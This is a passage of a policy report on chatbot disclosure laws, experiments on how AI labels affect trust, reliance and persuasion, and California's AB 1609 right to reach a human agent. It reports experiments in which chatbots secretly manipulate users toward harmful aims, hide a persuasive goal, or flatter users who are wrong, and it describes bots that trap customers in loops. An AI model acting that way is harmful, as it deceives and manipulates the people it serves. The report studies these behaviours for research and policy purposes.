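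Customers can also avoid a bot much more easily on a sales call than in a dispute. A customer who hangs up on an unwanted offer goes back to what they were doing, but one who closes the chat with Ellie, the clothes shop's support bot, leaves without a refund. If disclosure makes people give up on valid claims, it harms them and saves the shop money. The remedy is to offer another way to pursue the claim, such as a human agent, which a notice alone doesn't provide.

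### The commercial reason to disclose late or faintly

Some people concluded from the loan experiment that businesses shouldn't tell customers they are talking to a bot. Temple University, where Luo works, published an article about it under the headline *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot*. As a compromise, a company can disclose the bot late, which keeps more of the sales and still lets it say that it told customers the truth. But a customer who learns about the bot after deciding can't use that information in the decision, and the company has already let them act on a false belief.

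Under EU law, a loan bot can't wait until the end of the call to say it's a bot. Utah's general rule and California's SB 1001 give more leeway to a bot that makes an honest sales offer.

Even where the law fixes when companies must give the notice, they can make it as easy to miss as the one in Sara's greeting. Customers who miss the notice can't be put off by it, so a company that fears losing sales has a reason to choose the least effective kind. If a regulator sees no fall in sales after a new disclosure rule, it may be because customers missed the notice, not because they read it and didn't mind.

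A company can gain more from not disclosing its bot than it would lose in a fine. Suppose a small European lender with a turnover of €2 million built its own bot, and the bot's undisclosed calls bring in €200,000 of profit a year. If disclosure cut that profit by 79.7%, the lender would lose about €159,000 a year, while an authority could fine it at most €60,000 under Article 50. This is a pessimistic case, because the loss today may be much smaller (at 13%, it would be €26,000 a year) and an authority can also order the lender to fix the notice.

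Clear disclosure rules that apply to everyone reduce the temptation to hide a bot. A lender that discloses its bot loses customers to competitors that hide theirs, and requiring equally prominent notices from all lenders removes that disadvantage. Lenders might then find that human staff are worth paying for, since proficient workers sold as much as the undisclosed bot in the loan experiment.

The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an advertising trade body, prefers a narrower duty, with labels only where there is a material risk of misleading people. MediaPost reported that the second version of the bureau's disclosure framework uses the 31.5% figure to support this position. The bureau says that labels on harmless uses penalise advertisers "without protecting consumers". That is a fair point about an ad with an AI-generated background, but advertisers are poor judges of which uses are harmless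 because they stand to lose nearly a third of their clicks if they label them.

When the telecommunications company told customers about its human staff, more customers asked for them and the staff's workload rose. A company with a hybrid service that wants to save on labour therefore has reasons to play down both the bot and the people behind it.

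## Whether disclosure changes how far people rely on AI advice

Telling people that advice comes from an AI helps them judge it only if it makes them doubt wrong answers more than right ones. Most experiments on disclosure don't test this. They measure whether people trust the AI less or change their opinions less, and both can happen without people getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

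### Two error rates

Researchers usually measure mistakes in reliance with two rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that the person rejects. Someone who accepts 18 of 20 wrong answers has an over-reliance rate of 90%, and someone who rejects 8 of 80 right answers has an under-reliance rate of 10%.

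An experiment needs to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, because a person who rejects all AI advice avoids over-reliance but also rejects every correct answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance but only 8 reported under-reliance.

Even the two rates together can mislead. If a person already has the right answer and the AI agrees, the person counts as having relied on it appropriately, although the AI had no influence. Most of the 22 experiments therefore asked participants for their own answer first, then showed them the AI's answer and let them change their minds. This allows two more precise measures:

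- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person keeps their own answer.

A good notice would make people more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice is wrong (relative self-reliance), without making them less likely to drop a wrong answer when the advice is right (relative AI reliance). Measuring this requires people to record their own answer before they see the advice, which makes the test less realistic because customers rarely do that before they open a chat.

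### A worked example

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. When the user rejects an answer, they work the question out alone and get it right 60% of the time. Without a notice, the user accepts 90% of both the AI's right answers and its wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct after rejecting the AI | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 72 | 18 | 6 of 10 | 78 |
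| A label cuts acceptance of all answers to 70% | 56 | 14 | 18 of 30 | 74 |
| A notice cuts acceptance of wrong answers only, to 50% | 72 | 10 | about 11 of 18 | about 83 |

The label lowers over-reliance from 90% to 70% but raises under-reliance from 10% to 30%, and the user ends up with four fewer correct answers. Researchers who measured only over-reliance would conclude that the label worked. The notice that affects only wrong answers gives the user about five more correct answers.

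If a user accepts a share *a* of all the AI's answers, the AI is right with probability *p*, and the user alone is right with probability *h*, then the share of correct answers is *ap* + (1 − *a*)*h*. Accepting fewer of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike, helps only if the user is more accurate than the AI (*h* > *p*). For example, if Ellie, the clothes shop's support bot, were right about refunds only 40% of the time, the same label would raise a customer's total of correct answers from 42 to 46.

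An identity notice can't show people which answers are wrong, because its wording is the same for every answer. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about content labels, which give a category but no evidence about the item itself. An identity notice could help people reject wrong answers only if it prompted them to check and checking exposed the errors.

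Some experiments suggest that labels produce general scepticism. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, describe one by Altay and Gilardi in which the label "AI-generated" made people rate news headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them. The label had these effects on both true and false headlines, even when a human had written them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found lower accuracy ratings, but limited other effects.

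### Labels and persuasion

Persuasion experiments measure how far a message moves someone's opinion. They show whether a label weakens the AI's influence, but they can't measure appropriate reliance because they rarely involve a right answer.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by Gallegos and colleagues, analyses responses from 1,601 Americans, collected in July 2024. Each person read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing about who wrote the message.

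On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. This effect differed by only 0.11 points between messages with the AI label and those with no label, and given the margin of error, a difference of more than about 2 points is unlikely. The label also had no detectable effect on how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that labeling made little difference in live conversation. Their chatbot moved people's opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one, and they could rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points. An easy explanation is that nearly all participants knew they were talking to an AI, whether or not they saw the label.

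The explanation doesn't fit the written messages, because only 31% of readers who saw no author thought AI had written the message, while about 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The label changed who readers thought had written the message, but not how much it persuaded them. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that this is because the messages relied on evidence and logic, which readers may find credible whoever the author is. The label's wording may also have helped keep the message persuasive, since "expert AI model" sounds more impressive than "AI-generated".

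Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human. If labels did make the AI's arguments less persuasive, they would protect some people from being misled but leave others with false beliefs, so it isn't clear that this would be an improvement.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested more clearly one-sided advice, from a chatbot that took people's side in personal conflicts. The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on how far participants thought they were in the right, or on their willingness to apologise or make amends. The differences were tiny, at 0.05 and 0.03 standard deviations.

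People can also know that their adviser is a machine and still prefer it to human experts. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 407 people in Britain were told about a city's plan for flood barriers and a group of experts who recommended setting money aside for its risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then put questions to a chatbot that argued against the experts. Among those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% then rejected it, depending on the version of the chatbot. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it.

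The scenario was fictional and neither side was correct, so Yazan and colleagues can't tell whether participants over-relied on the chatbot. The chatbot also had the last word, and no group heard the same arguments from a person. The experiment does show that people can know an AI is involved and still defer to it a great deal. Trust and reliance again differed, as participants who rated their own AI literacy higher thought the chatbot less competent but were more likely to follow it.

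### Trust in people who admit to using AI

Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in the person who discloses it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants and methods fixed in advance. According to the summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), people who learned that someone had used AI trusted that person less because they saw the work as less legitimate. Trust fell whether or not they had already suspected AI use. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fall was smaller among people who liked AI or thought it accurate.

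These results concern how people judged the person who disclosed AI use, and don't show whether anyone became better at rejecting bad advice. They matter for services that combine AI with human work. If Priya, the clothes shop's helpdesk employee, checks a draft from Ellie and says so, customers may trust her less than a colleague who used AI without saying so. Honest employees would then be penalized even though a checked reply is probably better than an unchecked one.

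Labels can also change how people see unlabelled items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the others seem more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. At the clothes shop, customers might trust an unlabelled reply more, even if an employee approved it without reading it.

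Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A label may therefore lower trust more in a helpdesk where both humans and AI write replies than in an app where every reply comes from AI.

### A notice that led readers to check

The European Commission hopes that disclosure will make people more careful. The news experiment by Prajod and colleagues is one of the few to test this directly. They recruited 40 people around a research campus and gave each of them 12 short articles about politics or lifestyle that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Each participant first read four articles with no notice. Half then read eight with a one-line notice, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool", and the others read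 eight with a detailed notice that explained what the AI had done, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source. They believed tokens were limited, so checking one source seemed to leave fewer tokens for others. At the end of each session, they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

| | No notice | One line | Detailed notice |
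|---|---|---|---|
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Sessions after which readers would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

A one-line notice seems to have increased checking without reducing trust. The effect was clearest for lifestyle articles written largely by AI, where checking rose from 18% to 50%. Detailed notices lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. They also reduced subscriptions, although the overall fall just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Nearly two-thirds of participants still said they preferred the detailed notice.

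This is encouraging for disclosure, but the evidence is limited. The researchers excluded six participants who said they had missed or not read a notice, even though the instructions asked them to read it. The remaining 34 had all noticed every notice they saw. The articles without a notice also always came first, so participants may have checked more later because they had got used to the tokens. Eight said they spent a token because they had reached the last article.

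Readers usually checked because the topic interested them, not because of distrust. Using a token revealed only a news organisation's logo and the headline of the source article, which would rarely reveal an error. So although the experiment measured a real choice, it can't show that readers who checked were any better at telling accurate articles from inaccurate ones.

### When disclosure raises trust

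Disclosure doesn't always make people more suspicious. Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 people with training in statistics, computer science or machine learning to judge summaries of research papers. Each paper had one summary by its human authors, one that an AI had edited and one that an AI had written from scratch. Half the participants learned which was which. The others had to guess, and got 35 of 98 guesses right, about as many as expected by chance.

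People who knew how each summary was produced gave higher trust ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in the AI-edited summaries was 0.83 among those who knew and 0.28 among those who had to guess. For human-written summaries, the averages were 0.78 and 0.38. When participants saw all three versions together, 55% of those who knew the authorship preferred the AI-edited one, while those who had to guess showed no clear preference.

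In Akpinar and colleagues' study, trust in summaries written entirely by AI was 0.51 without disclosure and 0.54 with it. These figures don't support their conclusion that transparency itself creates trust, even in these summaries. The gain came from summaries that a human had helped produce, and people may have been reassured to learn that a researcher had written the original.

The comparison group was also unusual because its participants had to guess, so they were looking for signs of AI. Ordinary readers don't usually do this, and it could make anyone suspicious. The study had few participants, almost all of them experienced AI users, so the result may not apply to a bank's customers. Choosing a favourite summary is also a matter of taste, and nobody tested whether the chosen version was more accurate.

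### Notices that carry more information

If knowing only that AI is involved gives people too little to act on, a fuller notice might work better. Two experiments tested this kind of notice. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, revealed the manipulative tactics behind a chatbot's replies. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, gave people accuracy scores for the AI systems they could use. The table compares these notices with others from experiments already described.

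| What the notice disclosed | Participants in the experiment | Ratings of the AI | Beliefs, intentions or choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 1,500 | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Its persuasive purpose and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 1,500 | Colder and more manipulative | Opinions moved 6.3 points, about half as far |
| That it may agree with people who are wrong (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 2,610 | Slightly less trustworthy and objective | No detectable change |
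| The tactic and hidden aim behind each reply (Smith and colleagues) | 488 | Much less ethical and well-intentioned | Beliefs moved 3.3 points instead of 15.3 |
| The accuracy of each system (Erlei and colleagues) | 330 | Not measured | As much use of AI, but of better systems |

### Purpose, flattery and tactics

The card that halved persuasion quoted the chatbot's instructions. Participants learned which position it would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had been told to hide its goal. They argued back more during the conversation, and the card reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues. But the chatbot had also been told to persuade with facts and evidence. Some participants may have protected themselves from a one-sided case, while others may have discounted good arguments because of their source. The experiment had no measure that could distinguish between these two responses.

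The warning about flattery was more general, since it didn't tell people whether the chatbot was flattering them at that moment. Measuring only trust would have made the warning look effective, because trust fell by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but people remained just as sure that they had been right and were no more willing to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept such a warning in principle but assume that it applies to others. Flattery may also work through feelings that a warning doesn't change.

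The tactic notices were the most specific. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, participants asked an AI for advice on topics such as managing money, and the AI secretly steered them towards a harmful aim, such as taking high risks. After its third reply, a notice warned half the participants that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, explained the tactic and named the hidden aim.

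The tags reduced the shift in people's beliefs by 78%. They had less effect on whether people intended to follow the advice than on how ethical people thought the AI was, and no detectable effect on how confident people felt in their final beliefs. Even with the evidence in front of them, participants confronted the AI about its motives in fewer than one in twenty of their messages. Far more often, they disputed what it had said or carried on with the conversation.

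This effect on belief is large, but the experiment has two serious limits. All the advice served a harmful aim, so a participant could have done perfectly by rejecting everything, and the experiment can't show whether the tags would also have put people off good advice. It also had no group that saw only an identity notice, although everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

The tags also depended on information that a regulator or an independent app wouldn't normally have, because they came from a tactic the AI had to choose before writing each reply. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies. An AI classifier barely agreed with them, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

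For now, a notice about a chatbot's tactics or purpose would have to come from the company that runs it, and a company that wants to manipulate its customers has little reason to provide an honest one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

Nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis of experiments on AI labels. Smith and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that warning people about persuasion in general, or preparing them to resist it, had average effects of about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. The notice about the chatbot's purpose had a somewhat smaller effect (0.25) and the tactic tags a somewhat larger one (0.50), so both results are plausible. However, the older research is about warnings that someone is trying to persuade you, and an identity notice doesn't contain such a warning.

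### Accuracy scores

Erlei and colleagues came closest to testing the kind of judgement in the worked example. Participants did 30 short tasks, judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each task, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, while bad ones were designed to be right only 15% of the time. Participants earned money for correct answers and found out after each task whether the answer was right.

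Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw accuracy scores from earlier testing, which were informative but imperfect because a third of the bad systems had scored well. The scores did not detectably change how often people used AI, but people who saw them used bad systems less often. They also got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten when three of the ten systems were bad, and about 0.8 more when six were bad. When nine were bad, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

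Participants changed their behaviour and also got better results, which none of the identity experiments showed. But this depended on having a choice between systems, and a customer in a refund dispute has only Ellie. Participants also got immediate feedback on the tasks, which a shop's customers seldom get.

A further 30 participants saw enough information to identify the one good system among the ten with certainty. They still under-relied on it, giving it only 57.7% of the tasks although it was likely to be far more accurate than most of them. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or remaining distrust could explain this.

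Knowing a system's average accuracy helps people decide whether to use it, but not which of its answers to doubt. If the user in the worked example knew that the AI was right 80% of the time and that they were right only 60% of the time, their best simple policy would be to accept every answer. They would then get 80 answers right instead of 78, but their over-reliance would rise to 100%.

### Uncertainty about a particular answer

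People need information about individual answers to catch individual errors. An AI could flag its lowest-confidence answers, which in principle should help more than any notice at the top of the chat.

Results so far are mixed on whether disclosing an AI's uncertainty changes how people rely on it. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises an experiment in which highlighting uncertain words generally did no better. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment with an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty made users trust its answers less and agree with them less often. These users relied on the AI less, but agreement can fall for right answers as well as wrong ones. In research that Erlei and colleagues cite, radiologists made better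 decisions when the AI gave them a definite signal, but didn't use uncertain signals well.

Part of the difficulty is that even a good warning system may improve results only slightly. Suppose the AI from the worked example flags 30 of its 100 answers as uncertain, and 15 of those are wrong, so the flags catch three-quarters of its 20 errors. The user accepts the other 70 answers, of which 65 are right, and answers the 30 flagged questions without the AI's help, getting 18 right. The total is 83, only three more than if the user had accepted everything. An experiment with a few hundred people could easily miss an improvement that small, and it would shrink further if users ignored some of the flags.

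Interventions that make people think have done better in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The methods they list as improving appropriate reliance include getting a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which interrupts people to make them reason before they accept the AI's advice. Both take more effort than reading a notice. Most of the evidence comes from laypeople and paid online workers doing tasks that mattered little to them.

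A second opinion helps most when it comes from someone who knows more than the user. If the user could pass the 30 flagged answers to an employee who was right 95% of the time, the number of correct answers would rise from 83 to about 94. The same warning would then be several times more useful than when the user can only guess.

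## Laws that let a customer reach a person

Human contact rights are meant to give customers who doubt a bot's answer a person to turn to. California's AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, is one of the broadest such laws. The governor signed it on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Nobody can measure its results yet, but its text specifies what companies will have to do, and there is some evidence on how many customers want a human.

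### What AB 1609 requires

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. It protects California residents, as determined by their account address, so a Californian studying in New York keeps the right if the account still has a California address. It is unclear whether the text covers people with no account, who might include the man in the CFPB's report who disputed a debt through a chat that kept prompting him to log in.

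The law covers only paid services. It excludes "services or parts of services" that have a free option with paid upgrades, so someone with a free social media account has no right to reach a person. It is less clear whether a paying subscriber to the same service has that right.

A covered business must not represent its customer service chatbot as human. If the chatbot is likely to mislead a reasonable person, the business must also disclose clearly, in the medium the chatbot uses, that the chatbot is not human. This partly fills the gap left by SB 1001, which requires intent to deceive, and SB 243, which excludes customer service bots. If a chain with revenue of $600 million used Ellie, the clothes shop's support bot, it would have to disclose in a refund dispute that Ellie is not human.

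During its regular business hours, the company must also give customers a simple way to ask for a human on every channel where it provides customer service. It can do this by letting them type or say a commonly understood command. The June version of the bill also required this feature to be "clear and conspicuous," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026). The signed law omits those words, so a company may not need to show a button, and customers who don't think to type "agent" may never find how to reach a person.

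Once a customer asks, the business must make a good faith effort either to connect them to a human within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. The business chooses which, so a customer who asks on Friday afternoon might not get a call until Monday afternoon. An April version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), left that choice to the customer, who could also choose between text, email and phone.

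After the customer reaches someone, the business must try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and all waits to an hour in total. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests sent by email, web form or voicemail. A company that has no phone line on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to add one if customers can promptly reach a human in another way.

The law doesn't apply to credit reporting agencies, lines reserved for other businesses, or hospitals' communications about care and billing. The writer and campaigner Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, calls the exempt sectors "the worst offenders" and includes utilities among them. The exemption for utilities is narrower than he suggests. It covers phone and water services that comply with the state's own service rules, but not electricity companies.

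Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later violation, but the law doesn't specify whether each failed request is a separate violation. If it is, 100 failed requests could cost a company up to $995,000. If they all count as one violation, the maximum would be $5,000, or 0.001% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

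Customers cannot sue under AB 1609 itself. Doctorow says they may also find it hard to gather evidence for a prosecutor, because California generally requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to being recorded. But customers can save a chat transcript, which would show when they asked for a human and when one arrived.

### What "good faith" does to the 15 minutes

A company can miss both targets without breaking the law, but news reports tend to describe the 15 minutes as a firm limit. PYMNTS called it a "clock" in a headline, and Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) quotes Ars Technica as reporting that the request "must be met within 15 minutes" unless the company schedules an appointment.

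A company meets AB 1609's good faith requirement by adopting "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" intended to comply with the law. Good faith therefore depends on the standards the company adopts, not on how long a particular customer waited.

Suppose the clothes chain hires enough staff to answer last year's requests within ten minutes. A warehouse problem then delays thousands of orders, and for a week customers wait 50 minutes. The chain has probably complied, because its staffing plan was designed to meet the limit. If customers still wait 50 minutes a year later and the chain has hired no more staff, that defence is much weaker. The chain might still argue that hiring more staff was not commercially reasonable, but no court has yet decided the limits of that argument.

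A prosecutor would therefore need staffing plans, forecasts and perhaps internal emails, as well as records of waiting times. Companies have a separate defence for unforeseen circumstances and emergencies, including IT outages.

Some leeway is defensible because no company can predict every surge in calls. But a law can allow for surges and still hold companies to a measurable result, such as answering 90% of requests on time each month. The good faith standard applies only to waiting times and appointments, so a company can't rely on it if it gives customers no way to request a human or presents its bot as a person.

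### From five minutes to fifteen

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill in January 2026. His office's announcement, *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026), names District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union, as the sponsor.

The March version of AB 1609 gave companies five minutes to connect a customer to a person. Legislators later raised the limit to 15 minutes and removed a duty to run a complaints process for customers who couldn't get human help (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). By the committee hearing on 16 April, the bill required only a good faith effort to connect customers, which is also how the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) described it in May. The Assembly approved the final version 58 to 18.

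The union argued that bots trap people in loops when they need help with health, work or basic needs, and that the spread of these bots threatens workers' jobs. The complaints to the CFPB fit the first argument, though they don't show how common the problem is. The law does little to protect jobs, because it doesn't limit how many a company automates, and the human who answers can be a contractor and doesn't have to work in California.

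In April, a coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) called the original bill unworkable. It objected that the bill covered free services, seemed to require a phone line, and left it unclear which customers counted as Californian. The final law addresses all three points. The coalition also warned that strict time limits would rush staff, causing mistakes and weakening data security. This is a risk if a company meets the limit by hurrying calls already in progress. It can avoid that by hiring more staff or offering appointments, since the law doesn't limit how long a conversation can last.

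The coalition also predicted "massive costs", which can be checked against how often customers ask for a human. In the telecommunications experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues, 3.3% of chats included such a request. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chats a day would get 330 requests, which at ten minutes each would take 55 hours of staff time, or about seven eight-hour shifts. That is a modest cost for a company with revenue above $500 million. Real demand could be much higher, because employees in the experiment stepped in without being asked, and people may ask more often once they know they have a right to a human.

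By June 2026, CalChamber still wanted looser time limits, lower penalties and changes to the good faith provision. It also wanted to let companies use AI to address a customer's concern before passing the customer to a human. In a later request for a veto, which Doctorow quotes, the coalition supported human help "when needed". The disagreement is over who decides when it is needed. AB 1609 leaves that decision to the customer. If the company decides, a bot that wrongly treats the problem as solved can keep the customer from reaching a person.

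Doctorow replies to the business groups that companies can reduce calls by making fewer mistakes, and that customers will freely choose a chatbot if it is good. This is persuasive for calls caused by a company's errors, but less so for calls from people who prefer a human, since their preference may not depend on how good the chatbot is.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, criticised the bill in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), which was based on its March comment to legislators. It argued that a five-minute limit and a ten-minute cap on total hold time were too rigid, and that gaps in enforcement undermined the bill's aims. Legislators responded to the first criticism with longer limits, appointments and the good faith standard. Those changes strengthened the second criticism, because a flexible duty is harder to enforce.

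### Rules elsewhere

Four other measures show different ways to connect people with a human.

| Measure | Who must comply | What a person can get | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1609 | Businesses with revenue above $500 million | A human agent on request | Good faith effort to connect within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| New York City's proposed rule | Businesses that use automated customer service | The option of a human, and useful help from the automated system | "Reasonable and timely" help |
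| Spain's Law 10/2025 | Large companies and providers of basic services | A human on request | 95% of calls answered in under three minutes on average |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Companies selling financial services at a distance | A human before signing, and afterwards in justified cases | None in the directive |
| California AB 3030 | Health providers that use generative AI for clinical messages | Directions for contacting a human | None |

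On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service. Under the proposal, a business would commit a deceptive trade practice if it did not tell consumers at the start that they were dealing with an automated system, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. Automated systems include phone menus as well as AI.

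The city's most distinctive idea is to regulate the automated help itself. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the system would have to avoid giving irrelevant or incorrect answers and repeatedly sending people to menus that don't help. A bot that kept a customer in a loop could break the rule even if the customer never asked for a human. This would help people who don't know what to type, but "reasonable and timely" is as open to argument as California's good faith standard.

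The department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, told reporters that companies had used technology to "ignore customer complaints, stymie refunds, and avoid fixing building errors". The city also cited research by an advocacy group and a centre at Columbia Law School, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026).

Companies would probably keep using their chatbots under either law. A lawyer quoted in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026) expects them to plan for more staff and save less from automation.

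Spain's customer service law, passed in December 2025, bans companies from relying only on answering machines or similar automated systems. It applies to companies with at least 250 employees or a turnover above €50 million, and to suppliers of basic services such as energy and water. They must answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. Regulators can check this against call records, so it is much easier to verify than a requirement to act in good faith. Some callers can still face long waits, because the three minutes is an average and doesn't cover the other 5% of calls. Companies must also resolve complaints within 15 working days. They had a year to adapt to the law, so it is too early to know whether they meet these deadlines.

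The EU directive, which has applied since 19 June 2026, covers financial services sold at a distance, for example through a website. If the seller uses online tools such as a chatbot or automated adviser, the consumer can ask for a human before signing the contract. This right is mainly meant to give consumers an adequate explanation of the contract. In the loan experiment by Luo and colleagues, many customers stopped buying when the bot identified itself. With a right like this one, they could have asked a person about the loan instead of giving up.

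The directive is less useful in a dispute that arises after the contract is signed. Consumers can then insist on a human only in justified cases, and that person doesn't have to change the terms or reverse a refusal. The directive covers only financial services, so it wouldn't apply to a refund from a clothes shop.

### A notice with directions for patients

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), in force since 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must include a notice that AI generated the message and clear instructions for contacting a human.

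The notice must appear at the start of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat or video. In an audio message, patients must hear it at the start and again at the end. A patient worried about an AI-written explanation of a test result learns whom to contact from the same message. This is more useful than a notice alone, but the law sets no deadline for a reply, and the contact can be any suitable employee, so a busy receptionist's phone number might be enough.

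A message doesn't need the notice or the instructions if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed it. The patient can't tell how careful that review was, as with the European exemption for replies that staff have properly reviewed. The patient also doesn't get instructions for contacting a person.

Neither of the two Californian laws gives a patient who disputes a hospital bill with a chatbot the right to reach a person. AB 3030 excludes administrative matters such as billing and appointments, and AB 1609 exempts hospitals' communications about them.

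### Whether people want a human

The Assembly committee cites an Ipsos survey in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human, 85% said they usually needed one to solve their problem, and only 35% said chatbots solved their problems effectively. But people who answer a general question about chatbots may think of their worst experience, and they give up nothing by saying they prefer a human.

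In another survey, cited by the Senate committee, 81% of 594 consumers said they would rather wait at least a minute for a human than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 28% of that group, or about 23% of everyone surveyed, would wait more than five minutes. This includes the 16% of the group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, who would wait 11 minutes or more. A company that used all 15 minutes AB 1609 allows might therefore lose most of the people who wanted a human.

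The best evidence on what people actually choose comes from job interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel describe a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those who could choose, 78% picked the AI.

Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group. Applicants assigned to the AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by humans, were 18% more likely to start a job, and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. But about 5% of the people assigned to the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to it.

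The experiment is strong evidence that a stated preference for humans doesn't always predict what people choose. It is weaker evidence about disputes. An applicant may like an interviewer that is available at a convenient time and seems less likely to judge them, and they know that a human will make the decision. But a customer who was refused a refund by a bot has already tried the AI and wants someone who can change the result. The 78% figure also comes from one occupation in one country.

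The experiment let some applicants choose between two working options, which is roughly what a contact right is meant to create. If most people choose the AI, as 78% did here, the company needs fewer staff to serve the rest, which suggests that such a right need not be ruinously expensive. The result doesn't justify removing the human option, because the other 22% chose a person and some applicants who weren't given a choice dropped out.

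Demand for a human probably depends heavily on the task. Someone checking a delivery date may prefer the bot even when a human is available, but may insist on a human if the parcel disappears. A better test would let customers choose between an immediate bot and a human, with the wait for the human varied at random, for both simple questions and disputes. It would record what they chose and whether they got the right result.

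### When the person can't help

A right to contact a person doesn't guarantee that the person can change anything. AB 1609 requires a human customer service agent but defines that agent by the work they do, not by their authority. Zbur said customers deserved a human who could "understand their situation and help solve the problem", but the law doesn't require the agent to be able to solve it.

In the dispute over a $35 Apple charge, the supervisor apparently couldn't override the AI. If the same thing happened to a Californian in 2027, Apple could meet its duty under AB 1609 by connecting the customer to that supervisor in time. Doctorow argues that companies employ people in such jobs so that customers have someone to get angry at. He offers no evidence of how common this is, but scripts and limits on what staff can approve would produce the same result even if no one intended it.

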